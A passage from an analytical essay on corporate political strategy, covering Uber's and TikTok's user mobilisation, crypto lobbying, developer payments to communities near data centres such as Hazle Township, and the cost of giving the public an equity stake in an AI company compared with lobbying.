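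On 22 July the city shelved the cap. In a poll that Fortune (2015) reported two weeks later, 44% of voters disapproved of de Blasio, up from 40% in May. One of his aides attributed much of the rise to Uber's campaign, though a four-point change could easily be chance. The city's case for the cap was also weak. Meyer, a critic of the cap, points out in the commentary *Uber's New York Win* that the slower traffic had other causes, according to the city's own study.

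Quartz reported that city officials had said a cap could still come later. Three years later, in August 2018, the council voted 39 to 6 to freeze new licences for a year, according to *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018). The council also guaranteed drivers at least $17.22 an hour, CNN (2018) reported.

By 2018 Uber had even more riders, but many of the drivers it had claimed to defend in 2015 had turned against it and organised themselves. Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) describes how falling incomes had demoralised them. Several drivers had killed themselves, and others rallied outside City Hall in favour of the freeze on new licences, according to Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018). Existing drivers stood to gain from the freeze because every new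 car competed with theirs.

The one-year freeze is still largely in force. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) kept new licences restricted to wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and counted 14% fewer licensed vehicles than in August 2019. Yet the average wait for an Uber or Lyft was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, well within the usual range since 2018. Uber helped keep waits short by passing many requests in Manhattan to taxis. Riders never faced the empty map that Uber had shown them, so they have had little reason to campaign against the freeze.

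### Proposition 22

In September 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 5, which made it harder for companies such as Uber and Lyft to treat their workers as independent contractors (Mother Jones, *Uber and Lyft Just Bought Their Way Out of Employing Drivers*, 2020). Workers classed as employees would get benefits such as overtime pay and health insurance. The companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt themselves. It offered drivers minimum pay rates and mileage payments instead of full employee benefits (The Markup, 2020).

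Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, and later reporting put the total at $224 million. Their union-backed opponents raised only about $20 million, according to Route Fifty's *California Voters Approve Carveout for Lyft and Uber Drivers* (2020). The companies bought ordinary advertisements and also put their message in their apps and on takeout packaging. KQED describes a driver, Hector Castellanos, who started seeing it at work.

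The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote. Uber's and Lyft's shares rose by 11% to 13% before the market opened the next day, according to the Associated Press's *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers* (2020). Uber was worth a little over $60 billion at the time, so its shareholders gained roughly $7 billion.

The companies gave riders a selfish reason to vote yes by warning that employing drivers would mean higher fares and longer waits. But some voters may have thought they were helping the drivers. Welch argues in a thesis that the campaign misled many Californians by selectively presenting drivers' real experiences. The campaign had ten times as much money as its opponents and could repeat either argument until almost everyone had heard it, so we can't tell from the result how much riders' reliance on the apps mattered by itself.

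This victory has lasted much longer than the one in New York. Castellanos and others sued, but California's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court upholds proposition affirming Uber drivers as independent contractors* (2024). At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) notes that the court left a second legal question open. In October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise, but they remained contractors, and Uber and Lyft won lower insurance requirements as part of the deal. Uber had only persuaded New York's politicians to wait, whereas in California the companies wrote the law themselves, and legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

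### When consumers side with a company

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this kind of influence "platform power". They use "platform" to mean a company, such as Uber, Amazon or Google, through which huge numbers of people reach goods, services or information. Once people rely on a platform in their daily lives, politicians hesitate to interfere because they expect an angry reaction, so the company may not have to campaign at all. Thelen later applied the idea to Proposition 22 in an interview with Good Authority.

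Platform power is attractive to an automation company because it doesn't require many employees. Politicians often go easy on a manufacturer because it might close a factory, but Google and Facebook employ relatively few people for their size.

Culpepper and Thelen think a platform needs its users' goodwill as well as their reliance. Everyone relies on their electricity company, but few love it, and customers want the state to control its prices. They think a platform can lose goodwill in two ways. First, customers may discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, as when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big technology companies. The outrage helped to strengthen the European Union's privacy law. Second, people may start to think as citizens instead of consumers.

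Danish unions campaigned against Uber, arguing that its drivers were evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. They hired a comic actor to star in videos as "Poul Uberman", a fan of the service whose relatives and colleagues show him the damage it does. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017.

Culpepper and Thelen also point out that users need to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb's customers in New York are mostly visitors, so the city's politicians had little to fear from them when hotels, hotel unions and tenants wanted restrictions. Regulators who don't face elections can ignore users more easily. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million on a campaign in India for a free but limited internet service, and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation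 into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service.

These cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, and Culpepper and Thelen accept that platform power is too recent to test systematically. The distinction between consumers and citizens is also a little too convenient, because almost any defeat can be attributed to people thinking as citizens. Where users vote and who makes the decision are more useful for predicting whether a campaign will succeed, since a company can check both before it starts.

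### Users who ask for more than the company wants

*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from American states between 2012 and 2019, when ride-hailing companies were asking legislatures to make their services legal. The companies hired lobbyists in nearly all the states and got users to sign online petitions in some. The paper compares how each method was related to legalisation and to four safety rules the companies opposed: higher insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licences for drivers and yearly vehicle inspections.

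| | Chance of legalisation | Number of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies mobilised users | More than four times as high | Over 75% higher |
| Companies had more lobbyists (one standard deviation) | Almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

User campaigns were thus associated with the result the companies wanted but also with stricter rules, while lobbying was associated with legalisation and looser rules. The difference in strictness was modest in absolute terms. By 2019 the average state where ride-hailing was legal had about 0.8 of the four rules, so a 75% increase would add less than one rule.

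Riders wanted Uber to be legal, but they also wanted safe drivers. Uber's campaigns were linked to stricter rules when users could write their own messages to legislators, but there was no significant link when users could send only the company's text. The difference between the two kinds of campaign could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suggest that some users added their own demands, though the researchers couldn't read the messages. They also found that campaigns were more strongly linked to strict rules where elections were close and where newspapers had reported more on passenger safety, which suggests that a campaign can draw attention to problems a company would prefer to keep quiet.

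Companies may have turned to their users mainly in states where they faced the toughest opposition, and those states might have written strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to adjust for this, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They note that Uber's user campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its number of lobbyists kept growing. Uber may have learned that the campaigns had drawbacks, or it may have needed fewer of them once most states had legalised its service.

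A company that asked its dividend recipients to oppose a ban would run the same risk, because many might also write to demand a larger dividend.

### Support that looks manufactured

As many as 40% of Fortune 500 companies hire consultants to organise members of the public on their behalf, according to research by Walker that Wen and colleagues cite. Critics call dishonest campaigns of this kind "astroturf", after a brand of artificial grass. The term is usually credited to Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas senator. In 1985, after insurance companies organised a flood of letters to him, he said he could tell the difference between grass roots and AstroTurf, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The summary of Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* says that unethical campaigns of this kind are often ineffective.

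Officials have good reason to discount even honest messages if a company prompted them. A legislator who gets 17,000 spontaneous emails can assume that many more people feel the same way. But when Uber asked two million New Yorkers for help and 17,000 emails arrived, a sceptic could conclude that over 99% of its customers didn't care enough to write. Fraud makes officials even more suspicious. Walker has written about the millions of fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Some reformers want companies to disclose what they spend on organising the public.

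Support from groups that a company has funded can also look manufactured. When Comcast, a cable company, wanted to merge with Time Warner Cable, it enlisted the support of groups that had received its charitable donations. Regulators were unconvinced, and Comcast dropped the deal in April 2015.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

On 7 March 2024, TikTok showed many of its American users a message urging them to call their representative in Congress about a House bill that would force the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores. Users faced a much more concrete loss than Uber's riders had, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and six days later the full House passed it 352 to 65.

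The message cost TikTok almost nothing to send, but it seems to have backfired. Wen and colleagues quote a BBC report that callers often had no clear idea whom they were calling or why. TikTok's opponents feared that the Chinese government could use the app to influence Americans, and the campaign helped their case by showing how quickly TikTok could get thousands of Americans, including children, to contact Congress. Uber's opponents in 2015 had no argument as strong as national security.

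The bill became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day before Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, promised to delay enforcement, which he then did several times. In January 2026 a joint venture controlled mainly by non-Chinese investors took over the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. This was most of the sale Congress had wanted, and the app remained available to American users.

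Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but later credited it with helping him win young voters. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's idea that politicians are afraid to take away something people use every day, and it suggests that TikTok's users had more influence when they weren't calling politicians. But Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, was a large investor in ByteDance, so Trump had other reasons to change his mind.

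### Crypto owners

People who own cryptocurrency have a financial stake in how the government regulates it, although they bought that stake themselves. In August 2023 Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, launched Stand With Crypto to organise them. Federal regulators had sued Coinbase two months earlier, accusing it of running an unregistered securities exchange, and the industry wanted Congress to write more favourable rules. Stand With Crypto grades politicians from A to F and says it has signed up more than two million people.

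Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, raised about $200 million for the 2024 elections. It and its affiliates spent around $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Regulators dropped their case against Coinbase in February 2025. That July, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created rules for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The House passed a broader bill on crypto markets the same month.

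The crypto campaign is probably the nearest thing to a successful national stakeholding strategy, with millions of people who own an asset and an organisation that tells them which politicians threaten it. But it is hard to say how much the owners contributed. Only about 7% of American adults held or used crypto in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve survey, and Fairshake's advertisements were mostly about other subjects, presumably because crypto was not a popular cause. Politicians may have worried much more about Fairshake's money than about Stand With Crypto's members. Fairshake did poorly in the 2026 elections, but the 2025 law is still in force.

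### Could an AI company do the same?

Automation companies have begun to appeal to the public. In late 2025 Build American AI, an organisation linked to the super PAC network Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came closer to Uber's method in early 2026, when it emailed people in Washington, DC, asking them to press city officials for rules that would let it carry passengers. Waymo was in a weaker position than Uber because it was asking people to demand a service they didn't yet have. Uber usually started operating first, often without permission, so that any ban would take something away from its customers.

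AI chatbots also gained a huge number of users before most governments had written rules for them, and some of those users are very attached to them. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Such users might well resist a government that tried to take a chatbot away.

Most proposed AI rules wouldn't take away a service that people already use. A customer who can still use today's model may hardly notice a rule that delays the next one by 90 days, just as New York's riders hardly noticed the licence freeze. A tax on automation would be even harder to present as a loss to users, unless the company could convince them that the tax would raise prices.

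Many users already share the concerns of AI companies' opponents, such as jobs, electricity bills and safety. Most of the Americans Verasight polled wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, so if an AI company invited its users to write to Congress in their own words, many might ask for such reviews.

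## Can cash win over the neighbours of data centres?

An AI company can sell its software almost anywhere, but it has to build its data centres in particular places, and local officials in the United States can often refuse permission. Public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data-centre projects, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Many developers now offer money or gifts to the communities that could stop them. Most of these offers don't include a share of profits, but they directly apply the idea behind the stakeholding strategy, since residents lose a benefit if the project fails.

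### Hazle Township

NorthPoint Development, a Kansas City company, wants to build 15 data centres for Amazon on nearly 1,300 acres in Hazle Township, in the old coal region of north-eastern Pennsylvania. It calls the plan Project Hazelnut.

In November 2025, the township's supervisors rejected the plan by three votes to none. More than 200 residents filled the room, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for a national moratorium on data centres, had argued that the township's rules required its zoning board to hold a hearing first. NorthPoint appealed to the county court. At a state hearing in February, residents asked about drought, noise, old mine workings and the trout in a local creek, according to WVIA's *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026).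 NorthPoint said it would cool the buildings with treated wastewater and pay for the pipeline.

NorthPoint made its first large financial offer in May 2026, while the appeal was pending. The Dallas Post reported that a $30 million fund would help offset any short-term rise in residents' electricity bills and pay for other local projects. Later that month a judge ruled that the zoning board had to consider the plan, so the project could continue but still lacked approval. On 8 June the supervisors voted unanimously to suspend parts of their zoning rules for 180 days while they wrote new ones for data centres, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*.

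Sixteen days later, NorthPoint raised its offer to $165 million. Times Leader gives the details:

- $45 million would go to residents, at $10,000 for each eligible household.
- $105 million would go to the township, at $7 million a year for 15 years, for purposes such as a police force and lower rubbish collection fees.
- $15 million would pay for training, arts, recreation and youth programmes.

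The median household in Hazle earns about $60,000 a year, so the grant equals two months' income. But NorthPoint would pay it only when the first building gets its occupancy certificate, which allows people to start using the building. Residents would have a reason to want that building finished as well as the project approved, but they would also bear the risk of delay. Once they had the money, they would lose no further payment if the township blocked the other 14 buildings, though the township could still lose its $7 million a year.

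Opponents on Facebook called the package bribery. Inside Climate News' *Echoes of the Past in Pennsylvania Coal Towns’ Fight Against Data Centers* quotes an editorial in a local newspaper, the Scranton Times-Tribune, that called it "little more than a bribe". Some residents were interested, but many thought $10,000 was too little to make up for a fall in their homes' value, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). At the end of September the dispute was still in court, and the 180-day pause was due to end on 5 December.

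Ed Parks, who lives in a private community next to the site, told a reporter that NorthPoint was trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and those who live a couple of miles away. A flat payment does tend to have this effect. If a nearby house worth $250,000 loses 5% of its value, its owner loses $12,500, which is more than the $10,000 grant. A household on the far side of the township may come out nearly $10,000 ahead.

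That would help NorthPoint a lot in a referendum, but Hazle's residents haven't had one. The supervisors and the zoning board decide, and the people with the most to lose have the best reason to attend the meetings. Residents who want the money don't help NorthPoint much unless they say so in front of their neighbours.

### Gifts in other towns

Local leaders in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to block a $43 billion data centre for OpenAI and its partners. The developer sued, and the project went ahead under a settlement that included a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland and other local needs. The companies later gave the neighbouring city of Saline $10 million, about 0.02% of the data centre's cost, to improve its recreation centre. The city's mayor told Hoplamazian, in *Want an animal shelter?*, that he didn't think the gift had changed people's feelings much. He was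 still meeting residents who wanted to stop construction.

Google had less success in Osage County, Oklahoma. A volunteer fire department there turned down $250,000, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a data centre. County commissioner Steve Talburt also declined extra money for schools or infrastructure. He had earlier refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and secrecy is one of the complaints in the lawsuits over the project.

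Other places have approved data centres. In September 2026 the supervisors of Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, approved part of a 16-building complex by two votes to none. The project came with a $14 million benefits agreement, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). That is less than a tenth of NorthPoint's offer to Hazle, so the size of the package isn't all that matters. But the project still faced local opposition, and its approval doesn't show that the money won anyone over.

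Ellendale, a town of 1,100 people in North Dakota, got large benefits without negotiating for them. Its tax base has more than tripled since Applied Digital started building a data centre there. The mayor, Don Flaherty, expects it to reach $37 million within three years, up from $3.5 million. Residents also pay less for energy, because the local utility earns more by selling power to the data centre. But some rents have doubled, heavy trucks have damaged the roads and the data centre hums constantly. Flaherty thinks the benefits outweigh the worries, though Hoplamazian cites no poll of the residents.

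Benefits of this kind are harder to dismiss as a bribe, because they arrive through ordinary taxes and bills. But they don't guarantee lasting support. Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the country and has collected taxes from them for years. In 2023, 69% of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review reported that this share fell steeply in a later poll, which also found that support for tax breaks for large data centres had dropped from 61% to 37%.

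### The price people name

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 American adults, found that about 65% opposed a data centre in their area and fewer than one in five supported one. The typical respondent who didn't already support one named $10,000 as their price, the same amount NorthPoint offered Hazle's households a week after the survey was published.

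The survey then asked the 2,642 people who were opposed or had no opinion to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a deal with their local government that would give every resident a one-time tax rebate. They gave the smallest rebate that would lead them to say they supported the data centre. The median answer was $10,000, or $240 million in total for a county of median size. But 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million, and some said no amount would be enough.

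The median amount people wanted rose with household income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year to $25,000 for those earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. A developer that offers everyone the same amount will therefore tend to win over poorer residents first, and the richer ones may have more time and money to fight the project.

If people meant what they said, $10,000 each would be enough to win a local vote. About 17% of the sample already supported a data centre, and half of the other 83% would join them, bringing support to nearly 60%. Hazle's offer was smaller because it was per household, so a couple would get $5,000 each.

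The real price is probably higher. People with no opinion probably asked for less than firm opponents did, which would pull the median down. The question also described a tax rebate negotiated by the local government, which sounds much more respectable than cash from a developer that the township has just rejected. And because nobody had to give up anything to name a price, some people may have named a low one without thinking about the noise, and others a high one to show their anger or to bargain.

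Even an accurate median could mislead a developer, because people who would refuse anything below $1 million are about as numerous as existing supporters. In Hazle, a few hundred determined opponents were enough to fill a room.

### When a payment looks like a bribe

The best-known evidence that money can reduce support comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed its residents in 1993 and described the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). In the survey, 50.8% of residents said they would accept the waste. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident thousands of francs a year, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Raising the offer persuaded almost nobody who had turned down the first one.

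Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many villagers had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and that payment turned the duty into a business deal, which they judged to be a bad one. A generous offer might also make people suspect that a project is more dangerous than they had thought, though their survey showed little sign of this.

The Swiss result probably doesn't carry over in full to data centres. Switzerland had produced the waste and had to store it somewhere, whereas few people in Hazle feel a civic duty to host a data centre for Amazon, so a payment had little goodwill to destroy. The Virginia survey also suggests that money can increase support, at least when people are answering a hypothetical question. A smaller bribe effect seems more likely in Hazle, with the payment hardening the views of people who already distrusted NorthPoint.

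NorthPoint's timing can't have helped. It announced the household grants after the supervisors had rejected the project, a court had sent it to the zoning board and the township had just paused all applications. A developer can call a payment a fair share of the gains if it is included in the first plan, but after three setbacks it looks like an attempt to buy off the opposition.

### Paying for the wrong harm

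Research on older kinds of unwanted facility suggests that compensation works only when people think a facility is reasonably safe. Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling reviewed this research in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities* (1996). Money often helped to win acceptance for landfills and prisons, but did little for nuclear waste. In Nevada, the prospect of a rebate of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly change whether people said they would vote for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain.

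Data centres don't seem to fall on the easier side of this line, even though they are physically more like warehouses than nuclear waste stores. The National Security Institute has run one randomised experiment on which local investments people prefer, and another that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The comparison suggested that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities one by one, but judge a proposed data centre by what they think of the whole AI industry. Local amenities, such as a lazy river at the recreation centre, won't make somebody who expects AI to take their job feel compensated.

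A poll by the AI Policy Institute fits this explanation. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), 57% of 1,007 likely voters wanted to keep out a data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38% and a majority were in favour. The institute advocates AI regulation, so it has an interest in this result, and the voters had nothing at stake when they answered. But if the result is even roughly right, it is a problem for a company that hopes to use payments to avoid regulation, because regulation is part of what the public wants in return for its support.

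Payments can also leave the more ordinary harms in place. According to Third Way, a centre-left think tank, Americans will support data centres only if their communities gain substantially and don't bear the costs, and they don't trust technology companies or the government to protect them. NorthPoint's first fund at least addressed one cost by helping with electricity bills. The $10,000 grant is more flexible, but it doesn't make a generator quieter or refill a creek. Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that a group planning a data centre in Salem Township, also in Pennsylvania, has offered landowners $250,000 an acre plus $1 million for each house. Owners who accept can move away from the noise, but the neighbours who stay get nothing from the sale.

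Wind farms offer some evidence on whether a share in the project works better than cash. From 2009, Danish law required wind developers to offer at least 20% of the shares in a new project for sale to people who lived nearby. *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen, 2020) examined three projects and found that the share offers and other compensation schemes did little to increase acceptance. Some residents saw them as bribery, and the shares mostly attracted people who could afford to invest.

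Local ownership looks more promising in *Local acceptance of renewable energy* (Musall and Kuik, 2011), which compared two German communities. Residents of Zschadraß, where the community owned part of the wind farm, were more positive about their turbines than residents of nearby Nossen, where a company owned them all. But a community that sets up its own wind farm probably liked wind power to begin with. Such a community also helps choose the project, while the residents of Hazle can only accept or refuse one that NorthPoint designed.

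### What a town may trade for approval

Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept benefits from a developer in explicit exchange for approving a project. But the government can sign binding agreements about benefits connected to the harm the project may do. For example, a town can limit a data centre's use of water and electricity, or make the company pay for better emergency services that the centre may need.

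The US Supreme Court has set a similar limit on what governments can demand. Under a line of cases that began with *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* in 1987, a condition on a building permit must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A town could probably require a developer to repair roads damaged by the project's trucks, but it would have trouble making the developer pay every household $10,000.

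NorthPoint's grant avoids some of these problems because the company volunteered it and would pay residents instead of officials. But the supervisors must live in the township, so they may be eligible for the money themselves. This probably wouldn't disqualify them from voting, because Pennsylvania's ethics law generally allows officials to vote on matters that affect them in the same way as the general public.

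The law also limits what the grant can achieve. Pennsylvania's zoning boards are supposed to decide whether a project meets the written rules, and a payment to residents shouldn't affect that decision. Luzerne County's model rules, which Hazle's supervisors were considering, would keep large data centres at least 2,000 feet from homes. NorthPoint has promised only that its nearest building would be more than 1,500 feet from the closest house. If the township adopted the county's distance and could apply it to this project, NorthPoint might have to redraw its plan, no matter how many residents wanted the grant.

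Informal promises are also hard to enforce. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute warned that the money can stop if a company goes bankrupt or sells the project. This matters in Hazle because NorthPoint is building for another company. NorthPoint describes its offer as "binding financial commitments", but residents can't rely on that until there is a signed contract that they or the township could enforce. Lancaster, another Pennsylvania city, has a formal agreement that requires its developers to use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay $20 million into community funds. An agreement like this addresses distrust better than a larger payment does, because the city can check whether the developers have kept their promises.

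### The votes of November 2026

Local governments have been writing rules for data centres quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, of which two passed in 2024, six in 2025 and 33 in 2026. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them.

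These votes are a poor test of payments, because a general restriction on data centres doesn't take a promised cheque away from anyone. They do show the opposition a developer faces when it offers no payment. People who lived far from any proposed site could also vote, so the results suggest that the quiet majority a flat payment relies on may not exist in most places.

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. Harwood is a town of about 800 people near Fargo. Applied Digital, the company behind the Ellendale project, began building a $3 billion data centre there in September 2025. By the time of the vote, residents had already put up with a year of construction, and blocking the industry could have cost them the tax revenue without undoing the disruption. They could also look at Ellendale, in the same state, to see what they might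 gain. Either could explain the result, but so could local politics, and one small town is too little evidence to settle the question.

Even winning over a host town may not be enough. Only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, according to a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners (reported in Bove, 2026). Most of the others will never get an offer like Hazle's, but they can vote for state legislators. By the summer of 2026, legislators in 14 states, including Pennsylvania, had introduced bills to freeze data-centre development, Inside Climate News reported. Pennsylvania's bill would impose a three-year halt on large projects that lack full approval, even in a township that wanted the money.

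## Which strategy costs less

An industry can win votes for a politician by persuading its own workers or by donating money for advertising that wins over other people. Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), in *Votes or Money*, measured how American industries combine the two. For 86 interest groups, such as tobacco, insurance and steel, they compared donations to each member of Congress in the 1989–90 and 1999–2000 election cycles with the number of people the industry employed in that member's district or state.

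In a House district of 600,000 people, an industry's donations rise with the number of workers it employs, peak somewhere between 8,400 and 18,000 workers, and then fall. The largest employer was the top donor in fewer than 2% of districts. Guy Vander Jagt, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told an interviewer that one big company in his district had never done anything for him, and that he had scrambled to find baseball tickets for its people. He worked hard for it anyway because it was "the biggest employer in that county". AARP, which represents older Americans, gives politicians no money, yet legislators in several surveys named it the most influential interest group in Washington.

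Bombardini and Trebbi explain this pattern with a model in which each group bargains separately with its legislator. The legislator offers to support a policy, and the group offers votes and money in return. Its offer is worth this many votes:

v + αC

Here v is the number of voters in the group, C is its donation, and α is the number of extra votes that a dollar of campaigning wins. A larger group gains more from the policy, so the legislator can ask for more in return. But a larger group can also offer more votes in place of money, and money matters less to a legislator whom those votes have already made fairly safe. Donations therefore rise with size among small groups, where the first effect is stronger, and fall among large groups, where the other two outweigh it.

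The cost of one more vote is 1/α. In their working paper, Bombardini and Trebbi estimate it at $100 to $400, depending on the district. The published version, *Votes or money* (2011), gives an average of $145. These figures are rough. In about a third of districts, the best estimate fell at the edge of the range tested, $0 to $1,000. Earlier research that used election results instead of donations implies $16 to $390 a vote. Prices in general have also nearly doubled since 2000.

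Political spending also looks much less profitable when votes are counted as part of what interest groups give politicians. In 2000 American farmers received $22.1 billion in subsidies, while farm interests donated $3.3 million, a return of more than $6,600 on each dollar. But about 2 million farmers could also vote. If each vote was worth $400 to a politician, their votes were worth another $800 million, and the return falls to about $26. This partly solves Tullock's puzzle of why there is so little money in politics.

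### What few employees cost a company

A manufacturer with 50,000 workers in one state might bring a friendly politician 25,000 votes, if half the workers vote and all of those vote as the company wants. At $100 to $400 each, those votes are worth $2.5 million to $10 million per election. An automation company with almost no workers there would have to spend that much to match them, which is a fairly small disadvantage for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

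The true disadvantage may be larger. In the model, a dollar of advertising works equally well whoever donated it, but candidates in 2026 found that opponents could use AI money against them. Workers also talk to their neighbours and turn up at meetings, which advertising can't do. On the other hand, the manufacturer's votes are probably worth less than the model implies, because real workers don't all vote as their group has promised.

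A company could try to replace its missing workers with citizens who hold a stake. Suppose 120 million people vote in an election and a stake worth $42.6 billion changes the votes of 5% of them, which is close to the shift in the Israeli experiment with free shares. The company would win over 6 million voters at $7,100 each. If the effect lasted for ten elections, the cost would be $710 per vote per election, still well above Bombardini and Trebbi's range. Six million votes at their average of $145 would cost $870 million, although nobody could buy that many at the average price, because votes cost more once the easiest voters have been persuaded.

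### The price of a national stake

The $42.6 billion stake, 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion, is worth $125 per American and would pay each person $5 a year at a 4% payout. A 1% stake, the low end of the reported range, would be worth $25 per person and pay $1 a year. The typical person in the University of Virginia survey wanted $10,000 to support a data centre, 80 times each person's share of the 5% stake.

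OpenAI's valuation has since risen to $1.25 trillion, in a November round that raised $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 a person, and would pay each person a little over $7 a year.

Giving away newly issued shares takes no cash out of the company, but it leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of it, and OpenAI could have sold those shares instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI is seeking at most $20 billion in its current round, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. The $62.5 billion stake would be worth about three times that. If investors wouldn't buy that many shares at the full price, the gift would cost the owners somewhat less than $62.5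 billion, but still a very large amount.

Lobbying and election spending cost far less than the stake. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the $42.6 billion price of the stake would fund almost 9,000 years of lobbying. In 2025 the AI industry's clients paid Washington lobbyists a total of almost $130 million for AI work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 elections, and Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI, according to a report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. These three sums total about $274 million, which is less than 1% of the price of the stake and about a sixth of one year's $1.7 billion payout.

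### When the stake is worth its price

A stake can still be the better choice if it prevents a large enough loss. A company that lobbies spends K and has some chance of losing L to a harmful rule. A company that gives away a stake spends S and has a lower chance of suffering the same loss. If Δp is the difference between those two chances, the stake is worth more than lobbying when:

Δp × L > S − K

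The left side is the loss the company avoids on average, and the right side is the extra money it spends. Suppose lobbying costs $0.2 billion, the stake costs $42.6 billion, and the stake makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the rule than lobbying would. The stake is then worth the extra $42.4 billion only if the rule would cost the company more than $424 billion, about half of the $852 billion valuation.

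Few rules would do that much damage. A ban on OpenAI's main products might, but a 90-day wait before it could use a new model almost certainly wouldn't. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Stake | Extra chance of avoiding the rule | Loss needed to justify the stake | Part of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | $166 billion | 20% |
| 1% | 10 points | $83 billion | 10% |
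| 5% | 5 points | $848 billion | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 10 points | $424 billion | 50% |
| 5% | 20 points | $212 billion | 25% |
| 10% | 20 points | $425 billion | 50% |

Lobbying costs too little to affect these figures much. Spending $0.2 billion every year forever would be worth only about $2.5 billion today at a discount rate of 8%, and the loss in the main example would still have to exceed $401 billion. Dividing the percentage of the company given away by the extra chance of avoiding the rule gives roughly the share of the company's value that the rule would have to destroy for the stake to be worthwhile. A 5% stake that adds 10 percentage points to that chance is worthwhile only if the rule would destroy more than half of the company's value. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion raises the necessary loss to $623 billion, which is still about half.

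The approximation also gives a minimum for Δp. A company can't lose more than its whole value, so to pay for itself, a 5% stake has to raise the chance of avoiding a rule by about 5 points, even if the rule would wipe the company out. Nobody knows whether a stake could do this. Kang's study of energy laws found that lobbying changed a law's chances by only 0.05 percent, so 5 or 10 points would be ambitious. But lobbying is cheap enough to be worthwhile even with such a small effect.

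One correction helps the stake. The calculation so far charges the company the full $42.6 billion whatever happens, but if the rule passes, the shares it gave away lose value too. The public then bears part of a loss that would otherwise have fallen entirely on the owners. Let θ be the fraction of the company given away, V its value without the rule, and q the chance that the rule passes despite the stake. The stake is better when:

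L × (Δp + θq) > θV − K

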